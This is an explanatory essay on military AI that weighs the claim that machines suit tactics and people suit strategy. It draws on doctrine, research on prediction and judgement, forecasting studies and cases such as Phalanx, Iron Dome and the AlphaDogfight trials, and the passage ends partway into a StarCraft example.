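# Tactical and Strategic Automation in Military AI: Where Machine Speed Helps and Where Human Judgement Is Needed

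## What do tactical and strategic automation mean?

Automation means having a machine do all or part of a task that a person used to do. Military examples include guns that aim themselves and software that compares war plans, and writers on the subject sort them by level of war. Tactical automation gives a machine some of the work of fighting, such as detecting an aircraft, choosing a weapon to use against it, and firing. Strategic automation gives a machine some of the work of deciding whether to fight, for what aims, what losses and expense to accept, and when to stop. Many officers and scholars favour tactical automation and distrust strategic automation. They reason that computers are fast and battles are quick, whereas strategy unfolds slowly and calls for human judgement.

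Neither tactical nor strategic automation is new. Kenneth Payne, a political psychologist at King's College London, told the Carnegie Council in a 2021 podcast that directing artillery against fast-moving targets was one of the first problems computer scientists took on. A strategic example is VRYAN, a computer model that the Soviet KGB developed around 1979. It drew on more than 40,000 measures to warn of an American nuclear strike, as Emma Salisbury recounts in *Warbots*, a review for War on the Rocks.

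### The three levels of war

Armed forces commonly divide war into three levels. According to the US Army's *Levels of War*, a course text for soldiers, the tactical level concerns winning battles and engagements, the operational level concerns planning and running campaigns, and the strategic level concerns using military force to achieve national objectives.

A warship under attack is fighting at the tactical level. A missile that appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away, flying just above the waves at 300 metres a second, arrives in a little over eighty seconds. In that time the crew must detect it, decide that it is hostile and shoot it down. Suppose the ship is part of a month-long air campaign against the coast the missile came from. The campaign's commander works at the operational level, deciding which radar sites and airfields to attack first, how many aircraft to hold back, and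 whether to change the plan for the second week. Those decisions take days, and the commander can revise them. The government works at the strategic level. It chose to enter the war and must choose how to end it. Ministers may argue over such a choice for months or years, though a crisis can leave them only hours.

Goals are harder to state at the strategic level than at the tactical level. *MCDP 1-2*, the US Marine Corps' doctrine on campaigns, describes the goal of tactics as victory, meaning the defeat of the opposing force. The ship's crew know they have succeeded if the missile doesn't hit them. A government has to decide what would count as success, and it may change its mind as losses mount.

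The US Army's *Distinctions Between the Levels of War* describes the levels as a spectrum with no precise line between them. A crew that mistakes an airliner for an attacker, for example, makes a tactical decision with strategic results. The Army defines the levels by a decision's purpose and the size of the forces involved. Time is relevant only because fights tend to end sooner than wars. A sniper's shot is tactical even if the sniper waits two days to take it.

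### The targeting cycle

Much of the argument about military AI concerns targeting. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines this as the process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. It places targeting at all three levels of war because targeting connects individual strikes to a commander's aims. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the process into a cycle of six phases. Commanders first set the objectives. Staff then develop and rank targets, and analysts work out which weapons or other means would achieve the desired effect. The commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and assessors check the results to inform the next cycle.

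Air Force doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for targets known early enough to be written into the plan, from dynamic targeting, for targets that turn up too late. In the air campaign, an airfield that planners have studied for months is a deliberate target, while a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel one afternoon is a dynamic one. For dynamic targets, forces follow a shorter sequence that soldiers call the kill chain. The Lightning Press' *C-UAS Kill Chain (F2T2EA)*, a military reference guide, lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing a target means establishing what it is and exactly where it is, and the "target" step means choosing a weapon and getting approval to use it. The warship's crew go through much the same steps in their eighty seconds.

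A machine can take over one of these steps and leave the others to people. Software that spots launchers in satellite images automates finding and perhaps fixing, but not approval. A claim that a military has "automated its targeting" is therefore unclear unless it specifies which steps. Approval can also happen at different levels. Air Force doctrine classifies some targets as "sensitive" because striking them could harm civilians or have political consequences beyond a set threshold. These targets need attention at the national level even when the strike is a single bomb.

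### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

A decision-support system sorts information or recommends actions and leaves the decision to a person. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. John Harvey, a retired Australian air marshal, describes both kinds in *Artificial intelligence in the defence context* (2026). Israel's Gospel and Lavender are decision-support systems because they correlate intercepted signals, imagery and records of people's habits, then nominate targets for human approval. The close-in guns that defend a ship at the last moment can track and engage an incoming threat within milliseconds. When set to fire by themselves, these guns fit the definition of an autonomous weapon, even though they are purely defensive.

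Officers describe a person's role in such systems by its place in the "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. A person in the loop must approve each action. On the warship, for example, an officer presses a key before every shot. A person on the loop watches while the gun picks its own targets, and can stop it.

These terms describe who takes the final action, and are a much weaker guide to how much of the thinking a person did. Payne gave the Carnegie Council the example of an F-35 fighter pilot, who pulls the trigger but chooses among targets that the aircraft's software has already assembled from its sensors. The pilot is in the loop, but Payne pointed out that AI is too. He added that a military could turn a human-controlled system into an autonomous one with a single software upload, and that outsiders would find it very hard to tell.

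### How the claim took shape

The academic form of the claim owes much to a paper by Payne and Kareem Ayoub, then an AI researcher at Oxford, published in the *Journal of Strategic Studies* (online in 2015, in print in 2016). Ayoub and Payne distinguished narrow AI, which performs well in the particular setting it was built for, from general AI, a hypothetical system that could reason about any subject. They expected military uses of narrow AI very soon and saw general AI as a more distant prospect. Payne (2015) developed one strand of the paper in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, arguing that tactical AI would act "too quickly for senior command to control".

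The distinction between narrow and general AI soon merged with the one between tactical and strategic AI. A reviewer of Payne's 2018 book *Strategy, Evolution and War*, writing for Air University Press, treated "tactical AI (or narrow AI)" as one category. Under that usage, machines are limited to tactics almost by definition until general AI exists.

Payne's own wording was more careful. In *Artificial Intelligence*, published in the journal *Survival*, Payne (2018) wrote that "AI's immediate role, it seems, will be in the tactical domain". He gave two reasons. Strategic decisions rest on more ambiguous data, and it is less clear what a machine's reward function, the score it works to maximise, should be. The ship's gun can use radar tracks as data and missiles stopped as a score, but a government weighing a ceasefire has no equivalent of either. The word "immediate" makes this a forecast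 about what comes first, and Payne also saw a place for machines in strategy, as an "oracle" that would test leaders' pet theories without being subject to groupthink or wishful thinking. He expected tactical machines to have strategic effects too. For example, shoals of underwater robots at the ocean's bottlenecks, sensitive to tiny distortions in the earth's magnetic field, could make it harder to hide the submarines that guarantee a nuclear power's ability to retaliate.

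Salisbury put the thesis more bluntly in a War on the Rocks review of Payne's next book, *I, Warbot* (2021), concluding that militaries should consider AI only where it adds value, "in tactics, not in strategy". The argument rests on three kinds of creativity that Payne took from the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. Exploratory creativity searches for new things within given rules, combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas in new ways, and transformational creativity changes the rules themselves. Salisbury thought that machines had exploratory creativity, only appeared to have combinatorial creativity, and were entirely incapable of transformational creativity, a judgement that later experiments can test.

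Talking to the Carnegie Council about the book, Payne drew the line less sharply and in a different place. He thought it "entirely plausible" that an autonomous system would one day coordinate tactical actions at the operational level, for instance by calling up reserves. He expected people to keep a role at the strategic level for the rest of his lifetime, working in teams with machines, because the questions there are about what an opponent intends, how hard each side will fight and even what one's own side wants. He said there had to be a "firebreak" somewhere between the two levels where people come in, but admitted that it was not clear where.

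Payne's view has since shifted further. In *Minds Make Strategy*, Payne (2021) stated flatly that AI "makes no attempt to understand the minds of other actors". In *Will machines make strategy?*, an essay for Engelsberg Ideas written after the arrival of ChatGPT, he still calls the work of attack drones "basically computable" and says that strategic thinking has been much too difficult for AI "to date", but he asks whether that is about to change. Payne had asked a large language model, an AI system trained on text, whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The model's training data stopped in the summer of 2021. Nine times out of ten it rated an invasion "likely", meaning a chance of 60 to 79 per cent, and it gave President Putin's personality among its reasons. This is weak evidence of strategic skill, because it is one case chosen by someone who already knew the outcome, but it does show a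 machine producing the kind of reasoning about another mind that Payne had earlier said machines did not attempt. Language models also do not fit the older pairing of tactics with narrow AI, since one model can write code, summarise intelligence and discuss a ceasefire. In 2026, Payne tested such models in a wargame study.

The thesis has meanwhile settled into a standard form with three levels. Shafeeq (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Military Decision-Making in Future Warfare*, grades each level by its conditions and assigns authority to match:

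| Level | Time to decide | Risk | Room for error | Who holds authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical | Least | High | Most | Machine more than person |
| Operational | More | Moderate | Less | Person and machine support each other |
| Strategic | Most | Highest | Least | Person more than machine |

The grades are Shafeeq's own judgements and are not based on measurements. Tactical decisions are graded as having the most room for error, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that Shafeeq also stresses that a soldier's or pilot's life depends on their accuracy. The scheme does show that the division is a matter of degree. Shafeeq also wants AI to sort information and offer options at the strategic level, but would leave the decisions to people because mistakes there have the most serious consequences and AI is "not yet up to the task".

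### The time claim and the thinking claim

Two separate claims are at work in all this, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that machines sense, decide and act faster than people, and that speed matters more in battle than in strategy. Payne argued in 2015 that losing a robot may be better than killing the wrong people, but that pausing for guidance from above is a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines respond by themselves. William Barry, Chase Metcalf and Aaron Wilcox of the US Army War College use an example from chess in *Strategic Centaurs*, published by the Modern War Institute. A person and a computer together can play better than either alone, but the person adds nothing when they have only thirty to sixty seconds per move. Reaction times and results in combat can help test this claim.

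The other claim is that strategy needs a kind of thinking that machines lack. Salisbury says this is creativity, while Payne, in 2021, says it is a grasp of other minds. Comparing how machines and people reason about strategy bears on this claim, but measuring their speed does not.

The time claim and the thinking claim can each be true without the other. If only the time claim holds, it gives no reason to keep machines out of strategy, because a fast machine with good judgement would help with slow decisions too. If only the thinking claim holds, machines may still do badly in battle. Hunter and Bowen (2023) argue in *We'll never have a model of an AI major-general* that war demands abductive logic, which reasons from incomplete signs to the most plausible explanation, while machine learning relies on induction, which generalises from past cases. They conclude that AI has limited use in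 tactical as well as strategic command, and that more data or computing power will not help. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, instead expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within about a decade and upend strategic thought altogether.

Some defenders of the division are also concerned with who ought to decide. Barry, Metcalf and Wilcox argue that an AI acting as a general raises moral questions that data cannot fully measure, and Harvey points to democratic accountability. These concerns could hold even if the machine were the better strategist, so tests of speed or skill will not settle them.

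The two claims usually imply the same arrangement, because most tactical decisions are quick and most strategic ones are slow. They conflict when a strategic decision must be made quickly. Shafeeq, whose table gives the strategic level the most time, also reports that some are considering using AI to order a retaliatory strike when a missile that might carry a nuclear warhead is approaching. That decision should go to a machine under the time claim but stay with a person under the thinking claim.

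## Why might machines suit battle and people suit strategy?

The simplest argument for the division is about how much a saved second matters. The missile that gave the warship's crew about 83 seconds would leave them only 28 if it flew at 900 metres a second instead of 300. In an invented example, an officer needs 20 seconds to read the display, decide that the contact is not an airliner and press the key, and the ship's own missile then needs 15 seconds to reach its target. The crew have time for several shots at the slower missile, but with the faster one only 8 seconds remain after the officer acts, so the ship's missile arrives too late. A machine that decided in one second would leave 27 seconds, enough for the ship's missile to reach its target.

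If a government deliberates for ten days over whether to enter a war, software that saves one minute shortens the process by less than 0.01%. That saving would not justify even a slightly worse decision.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't settle which decisions suit machines. Some tactical decisions aren't urgent, and planners who have had months to study an airfield gain little from a machine that approves the strike in a second. Using one minute for the comparison also understates how much time machines could save in strategy. If officials spend six of the ten days collecting reports and costing options, software that does this work in one day would give ministers five more days to debate. A fast decision also helps the ship only if it is a good one, and a gun that destroys an airliner within a second hasn't protected the ship. Even when people are too slow for a job, that doesn't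 show that a machine can do it.

### Data, prediction, judgement and action

*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020) divides every decision into four components. Data are the information coming in. Prediction, in the statistical sense, means using the data to fill in missing information, which includes recognising what is there now as well as estimating what will happen next. Judgement means deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Action means carrying out the choice. Officers know much the same cycle as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

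On the warship, the radar supplies data and software predicts whether the contact is a missile or an airliner. Deciding whether to fire also requires a judgement about how harmful each mistake would be. Let *p* be the probability that the contact is a missile, *M* the harm of failing to shoot at a real missile, and *A* the harm of shooting down an airliner. If a shot always hits, the average harm is *p* × *M* from holding fire and (1 − *p*) × *A* from firing. The crew should therefore fire when *p* is greater than *A* ÷ (*A* + *M*). If their government considers the two mistakes equally bad, the threshold is 50 per cent. If it considers the loss of the airliner nine times worse, the threshold is 90 per cent. Better sensors and software improve the estimate of *p*, but they cannot determine *A* and *M*, which depend on what the government values.

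Goldfarb and Lindsay expect data and judgement to become more valuable as machines make prediction easier, just as people buy more butter when bread gets cheaper. An armed force that can predict more easily will make many more predictions. Each one needs good data and is useless until someone has decided how to value the possible answers. Goldfarb and Lindsay see precedents in earlier waves of automation. Industrial machines took over much of the moving and firing, and digital systems later took over much of the work of collecting and sending information. Both times, the strain moved to other parts of the cycle and often created more human work there. *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), their longer article in *International Security*, concludes that greater reliance on AI will make people more important in war.

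A machine can still make a whole decision if people can settle the judgement in advance. A ship's captain can set the firing threshold in port, and the software can apply it to every contact for the rest of the voyage. This concentrates authority at the top. Where situations vary too much, someone has to weigh each prediction as it arrives, and authority spreads to junior staff. If ten yes-or-no facts affect how bad a mistake would be, such as whether a truce is in force or an ally's ship is nearby, people would have to think through 1,024 combinations in advance, and with twenty such facts, more than a million.

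Putting data and judgement together gives Goldfarb and Lindsay a table for sorting military tasks:

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear judgement** | Automation has the advantage: logistics and administration | Automation is risky: a weapon with clear orders and poor data hits the wrong target |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence and planning | People have the advantage: strategy and command |

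The table sorts tasks by the quality of their data and the difficulty of the judgement they require, whether they are tactical or strategic. A ship's gun in an empty ocean belongs near the top left. The same gun belongs further right in a crowded strait, where airliners climb out of a nearby airport and the radar picture is confused. It also belongs further down if the government has not decided what risks to civilians it will accept. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that poor data and difficult judgement are normal in military operations. They expect full automation mainly in logistics and administration, so their view differs from the slogan that machines suit battle.

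An enemy can also move a task from one cell to another. Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that once AI becomes good at solving a problem, a capable opponent will change the problem by adopting tactics the software was not trained on, corrupting its data or presenting targets that are morally harder to strike. Commercial systems, such as those that plan delivery routes, do not usually face opponents who try to corrupt their maps.

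The economic argument for this division of labour is weakest in strategy, where it is most needed. *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) formalises the argument with a decision-maker who chooses between a safe action and a risky one, and who must work out how good or bad the risky one would be in each possible situation. In this model, better prediction raises the value of judgement only if judgement is not too difficult. In complex settings, the effect depends heavily on whether better prediction allows people to automate the decision. Strategy is complex and its judgements are among the hardest anyone makes, so the model does not generally imply that AI will make human judgement more valuable there.

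Prediction and judgement may also not separate cleanly. Goldfarb and Lindsay wrote when most military AI classified images or estimated quantities. Militaries now use agents built on large language models to combine data, analyse intelligence and manage battles, and Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that these agents take over initiative and interpretation as well. An agent that chooses which reports to merge and which lead to follow has already partly decided what matters. The commander who receives its summary still formally sets the values, but works with a picture shaped by priorities that someone else chose, or that no one chose.

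A defender of the model can reply that somebody must still be responsible for the preferences the machine acts on. That reply concerns who ought to decide, which is a separate question from who decides more skilfully.

### Why war disrupts automation

Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that commercial AI has good data and clear goals because of institutions, meaning the shared rules and standards that make people's behaviour regular. A ride-hailing company can automate routes and bills because it has standardised maps and records of past trips, and works in a country where contracts are enforced and roads stay in place. War disrupts these conditions, because roads are destroyed and people lie about where they are going.

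Lindsay also argues that wars tend to start where predictions have already failed. Because fighting harms both sides, two governments that agreed on who would win, and on how much each side cared, would usually prefer a deal that reflected the likely result. When war breaks out anyway, at least one of them has probably misread the balance of power or interests. This argument is strongest for decisions about whether to fight and on what terms to stop. It matters much less to the warship, because an incoming missile follows the same physics even if the government that fired it has misjudged the war.

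Lindsay tests the claim against eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell regard as favourable to machine learning. The task should turn well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, and large digital sets of examples should exist. Feedback should be clear and goals measurable. The task should not require physical dexterity, a detailed explanation of each decision, or long chains of reasoning that draw on wide background knowledge. Some error should be tolerable, and the pattern the machine learns should not change quickly. Lindsay finds that all of these conditions except tolerance for error are difficult to meet in war, and that even error is not tolerable in a hostage rescue or a nuclear operation.

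Some of the eight conditions have held up better than others. Large language models can now reason at length, drawing on very broad background knowledge, which weakens the objection on that point, although Hunter and Bowen would still say that they lack abductive logic. The condition about change has held up well because, if AI makes war faster, as its advocates expect, the patterns it has learned will also go out of date faster.

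The best historical case in Lindsay's article is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's project to shoot down ballistic missiles. Its designers wanted automation because people could not react in time. David Parnas, a computer scientist on the project's advisory panel on battle-management computing, resigned over it. The software had to rely on assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change during an attack, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions. Parnas pointed out that military software usually becomes reliable through repairs in the field, with programmers flown to ships by helicopter, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

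The time argument and the data argument conflict here, because the task was urgent enough to require a machine but too unfamiliar for anyone to trust one. However, Parnas's objection applies most strongly to systems that must work the first time. Defences against smaller missile attacks have since been used repeatedly in combat, which gives engineers the chance to find and correct faults.

Lindsay concludes that the more institutionalised a task is, the better it suits automation. War always has some structure, because geography restricts movement and armies break complicated operations into drills and standard procedures. Supply, personnel, medicine and much intelligence analysis run on such routines and resemble civilian work, so Lindsay rates them as more promising for automation than lethal drones. However, this theory is too easy to fit to results afterwards, because whenever an automated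 weapon succeeds, one can say that its task must have been institutionalised. Using the theory to forecast success would require assessing the data, goals and routines before the weapon goes into action.

### Experience and feedback

People who favour human control of strategy often appeal to the intuition of experienced leaders. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), written by two psychologists from rival traditions, gives a way to test that appeal. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, imagined how it would play out and used it if it seemed to work. More than a decade of real and imagined fires had taught them which patterns to look for. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he knew who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive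 value, but he still felt certain.

Kahneman and Klein agreed that skilled intuition requires an environment with valid cues, meaning stable links between what a person can observe and what happens next, and long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. Confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold, since a wrong intuition feels much like a right one. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician became known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid, but he was infecting them by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. A government that predicts a neighbour's hostility and arms against it may similarly risk provoking the hostility it predicted.

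Many tactical tasks meet both conditions. An air-defence crew can practise against dozens of simulated attacks in a day and learn within seconds whether each shot hit. A head of government may decide on war once or twice in a career. The results take years to arrive, and historians may still disagree about whether the decision was right. Kahneman and Klein classed long-term political forecasting as a "zero-validity" environment, where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. They grouped warfare with poker, as an activity in which good moves reliably improve the odds without guaranteeing success, but did not distinguish tactics from strategy.

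The shortage of past cases makes strategy hard to learn for both machines and people. A learning system needs many examples with known outcomes, but Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that there are at most hundreds of recorded uprisings, compared with vastly more weather events. Human strategists read about the same few crises that appear in a language model's training text, and they have lived through fewer. If people have an advantage in strategy, it must come from something other than accumulated practice.

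National security officials appear to be overconfident in their judgements. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed more than 60,000 assessments by officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, who were enrolled at institutions such as the US National War College and the Canadian Forces College. The officials estimated how likely various statements about the present and future world were to be true. When they put the chance at 90 per cent, the statements were true only about 60 per cent of the time, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025). They were also especially prone to false positives, believing things that were not true.

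Friedman's study undercuts the idea that a career in security produces reliable intuition about uncertain events. It also suggests that the officials' intuition was unreliable partly because they lacked feedback, since two minutes of training significantly improved their performance. But judging statements is only one part of strategy, and the study did not test whether the officials could set aims or negotiate.

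Later research has softened Kahneman and Klein's verdict on political forecasting. They relied on work by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had found that experts did no better than newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024), Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues examined forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

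A follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, reports the scores on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On 25-year forecasts about nuclear weapons, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89. The researchers had chosen slow-moving questions to give forecasters a reasonable chance of success, and according to the follow-up, most of them may have been easy. Even so, some strategic questions clearly reward knowledge. Feedback was slow, since the longest forecasts took 25 years to score. When Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, looked into long-range forecasting, it searched for old predictions to check because a proper new experiment would need at least ten years to produce results.

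Kahneman and Klein cite evidence against keeping machines out of uncertain work. In a review of 136 studies comparing professional judgement with mechanical rules, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology, the rules did better in 63, the professionals did better in 8, and the other 65 showed no difference. When cues are weak, formulas detect faint regularities and apply them more consistently than people do. Formulas also do better when cues are very strong, because people's attention lapses. The warship's gun benefits from this second advantage. The advantage with weak cues can help in strategy only where there is a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions that stay much the same. Banks have all three for loans. Governments may have them for a few recurring questions, such as how often ceasefires collapse within a year, and on those a simple statistical model could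 well beat an experienced minister.

### Checking descriptions and checking forecasts

Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, an article from the US Army War College, argues that a commander can tell whether to believe a machine's description of the present far more easily than its advice about the future. If software labels a shape in a photograph as a tank, somebody can in principle go and look, and engineers can retrain the software if the label was wrong. A plan, or an estimate of what the enemy intends, is not yet true or false when the commander has to act on it. Even the outcome may not show whether the advice was sound, because the best available plan can still fail and one based on a coincidence in the data can succeed.

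Tactical systems make forecasts too, so the difference between description and forecast does not exactly match the levels of war. A prediction of where a ballistic missile will land, for example, rests on physical laws and can be checked within minutes. Probasco and colleagues exempt such predictions from the extra scrutiny they want for forecasts of uprisings or enemy moves. They make a similar point about simulation, which many developers hope will replace missing data. Engineers can test a simulated missile against a real one, but nobody understands the causes of political decisions well enough to test a simulated cabinet that way. Battle can also be hard to model. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that, apart from models based on physics, few tactical or operational models have been adequately validated.

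People can check forecasts in bulk, as Friedman did, by collecting everything someone rated at 90 per cent and counting how much of it came true. This method needs many cases. If a tactical system gets 900 of 1,000 similar cases right, its true success rate probably lies between about 88 and 92 per cent. If a strategic adviser gets nine out of ten right, the equivalent range is about 55 to nearly 100 per cent, which is too wide to tell an excellent adviser from a mediocre one. Even that range assumes that the ten cases were alike and that everyone agreed on the outcomes. Acting on a strategic forecast can also change the outcome. If a government reinforces a border because its adviser predicted an invasion, and no invasion comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or the reinforcements may have deterred the attack.

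Probasco and colleagues suggest wording that makes advice easier to check. A system could report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same warning signs, rather than give a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. An analyst can inspect the record of those cases. The commander must still decide whether the present case resembles them, which in strategy is often the hardest part.

A staff can immediately check only some of the claims in most plans. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a wargame at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked a system running the GPT-4o language model for a plan. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, which the players realised only thirty minutes into the game. A careful officer could have found that fault beforehand by comparing the plan with the forces available, but that comparison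 would not have shown how the enemy would respond. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and newer models may well catch errors of this kind. They also doubt, for reasons that depend less on the model, that a machine can make up for missing data by playing thousands of simulated games against itself. Self-play works in chess, where the rules are complete, but a simulation of war has the same gaps as its designers' knowledge.

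Pfaff proposes asking whether people and software together can detect and correct errors in their understanding of events, as well as whether the software is reliable. This approach suits a campaign, in which a commander can revise the plan every few days, but it helps less with an irreversible decision such as entering a war.

### Where the theory puts the boundary

If these arguments are right, machines will do best where data are good, feedback is prompt and people agree on the aim. Many tactical tasks meet these conditions and most strategic decisions do not, which is why giving tactics to machines and strategy to people so often looks right. Tactical tasks that don't meet the conditions, and strategic decisions that do, are a better test of these arguments.

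Some urgent tactical tasks are likely to be hard to automate. A soldier at a checkpoint may have five seconds to decide whether the driver of a speeding car is an attacker or a frightened parent. A machine could decide faster, but few reliable cues distinguish the two, the soldiers may never learn who was in the cars that turned back, and protecting the soldiers conflicts with protecting civilians. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's table, this decision is close to strategy and command. An enemy weapon used for the first time poses a milder version of the problem, because the aim is clear even though no data exist yet.

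Some strategic staff work, however, should be easy to automate. A government fighting a long war needs to know how many months its ammunition will last. It can get the figures from its own depots and check each estimate against the next month's deliveries and firing, and nobody disputes the purpose. The data may still be inaccurate, since Probasco and colleagues observe that commanders struggle to get accurate information about their own forces. Early uses of language models tend to be office work of this sort. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a report by executives of Scale AI, a company that sells AI systems to the US military, which said the tools were mainly helping junior staff with tasks such as "summarizing emails or drafting memos". The company was arguing for more ambitious products, so it had a motive to make current uses sound modest. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects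 militaries to give AI agents work ranging from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations over the next few years.

Agreement on aims is the easiest of the three conditions to misjudge, because people can mistake a measure for an aim. During the Vietnam War, the US defence secretary Robert McNamara used counts of enemy dead to measure progress. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, an article from Marine Corps University, lists this among the historical failures of measurement in war. The count showed little about whether the United States was getting closer to a political settlement it could accept. Yet maximising it would have seemed an ideal task for software, because it gave officials plenty of data, regular feedback and a clear score.

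The boundary can also move during a war. A defence against drones that performs badly in the first month may have thousands of recorded attacks to learn from by the sixth. But much of that record loses its value when the enemy changes its drones.

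## Where has machine speed helped in combat?

Machine speed has helped most clearly in defending ships and towns against missiles and rockets, where people often cannot act in time. The evidence from other tactical tasks is more mixed. Software has flown fighters in mock dogfights, guided drones to targets after jamming cut the link to their pilots, and drafted battle plans in seconds. But some of the gain came from advantages other than speed, such as perfect information about the opponent or data that people had tidied in advance. Like the dogfights, most of the planning results come from tests rather than combat.

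### Missile and rocket defence

Phalanx is a last-moment defensive gun like the one protecting the warship in the earlier examples. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15*, it automatically detects, evaluates, tracks and engages anti-ship missiles and fast aircraft, then assesses whether it has destroyed them. It also stops firing by itself and underwent operational tests at sea in 1977, according to the Federation of American Scientists' reference page *MK 15 Phalanx Close-In Weapons System (CIWS)*.

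No person could approve each shot Phalanx fires. The gun is effective out to about 1,500 metres, according to *Phalanx CIWS*, a volunteer-written Fandom encyclopedia entry. A missile flying at 300 metres a second covers that distance in five seconds, and one flying at 900 metres a second takes less than two. The officer in the earlier example needed 20 seconds to decide. If the gun kept firing at wreckage, it could also run out of ammunition before the next missile arrived. *MK-15 Phalanx*, an equipment guide from Military.com, gives a rate of fire of 4,500 rounds a minute and a magazine of 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of firing.

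People decide beforehand, when they switch the gun to automatic and set the limits within which it may fire. The software then checks things it can measure, such as whether an object is approaching, how fast it is moving and whether it could still turn to hit the ship, but it does not identify the object. The Block 1B version of the gun keeps a person in the loop against small boats and helicopters, which are slower and easier to confuse with harmless traffic.

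In January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely used Phalanx in the Red Sea to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. Phalanx's best-known errors involved objects that met the firing criteria but were not threats. During the 1991 Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate fired at the chaff, and some rounds hit the Missouri. In a 1996 exercise, the Phalanx on a Japanese destroyer shot down the American aircraft towing its practice target.

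Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, defends a large area with missiles. Its crews write rules called doctrine statements, which the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes in *Army of None*. A rule might cover any contact that flies low and fast from a certain direction and gives no friendly identification signal. The crew also choose how Aegis responds to a match. It can recommend a shot and wait for approval or, in a mode called Auto-Special, fire unless somebody stops it. In Goldfarb and Lindsay's terms, the crew exercise judgement in advance when they write these rules.

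Iron Dome, Israel's defence against short-range rockets, saves interceptors by not firing at most rockets that would land harmlessly. Its radar tracks a rocket, software calculates where it will land, and the system fires only if that point is in an area the military has chosen to protect.

Israel's military and Rafael, the company that makes Iron Dome, have put the system's success rate at around 90 per cent, but that figure covers only the rockets it tried to stop. If militants fire 100 rockets and 60 are heading for empty fields, destroying 36 of the other 40 gives a rate of 90 per cent. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued from videos of the fighting in 2012 and 2014 that fewer than one in ten interceptions destroyed the warhead. Israeli engineers rejected his claim, and independent researchers lack the radar records that could settle the dispute.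 Low casualties in Israeli towns are consistent with a high success rate, but sirens and shelters also saved lives.

### Air combat

In August 2020, an AI agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator at the AlphaDogfight Trials, run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The agent relied heavily on head-on gun attacks, which require very fine aim and which US training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. The simulator also gave the agent its opponent's exact position and speed, while the pilot had to keep the enemy in view through a headset. The result therefore reflects faster reactions, steadier aim, better information and tactics that accepted more risk, and five fights are too few to determine how much each contributed.

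DARPA and the US Air Force then moved such agents into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, during which engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In September 2023 it flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The two aircraft came within about 600 metres of each other at 1,900 kilometres an hour, fast enough to cover that distance in just over a second. The safety pilots did not have to take over during the fights. The flights showed that software could dogfight without breaking safety rules, but DARPA did not disclose who won, so the public results do not show whether it could beat a human pilot.

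In 2025 the German company Helsing and the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested an AI agent called Centaur in a Gripen E fighter, including against another real Gripen. These were fights beyond visual range, in which pilots manoeuvre for a missile shot at an opponent they cannot see. Centaur flew the aircraft and told the pilot when to fire. Reflexes matter less at that distance, so the task tests planning better than a gunfight does. The published results come from the two companies.

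### Separating speed from planning

A video game allows a cleaner comparison because programmers can cap how fast a machine acts. In StarCraft II, players build an economy and an army and fight in real time, without seeing everything their opponent does. In December 2018, AlphaStar, a program built by the AI company DeepMind, beat the professional player MaNa in five games in a row.

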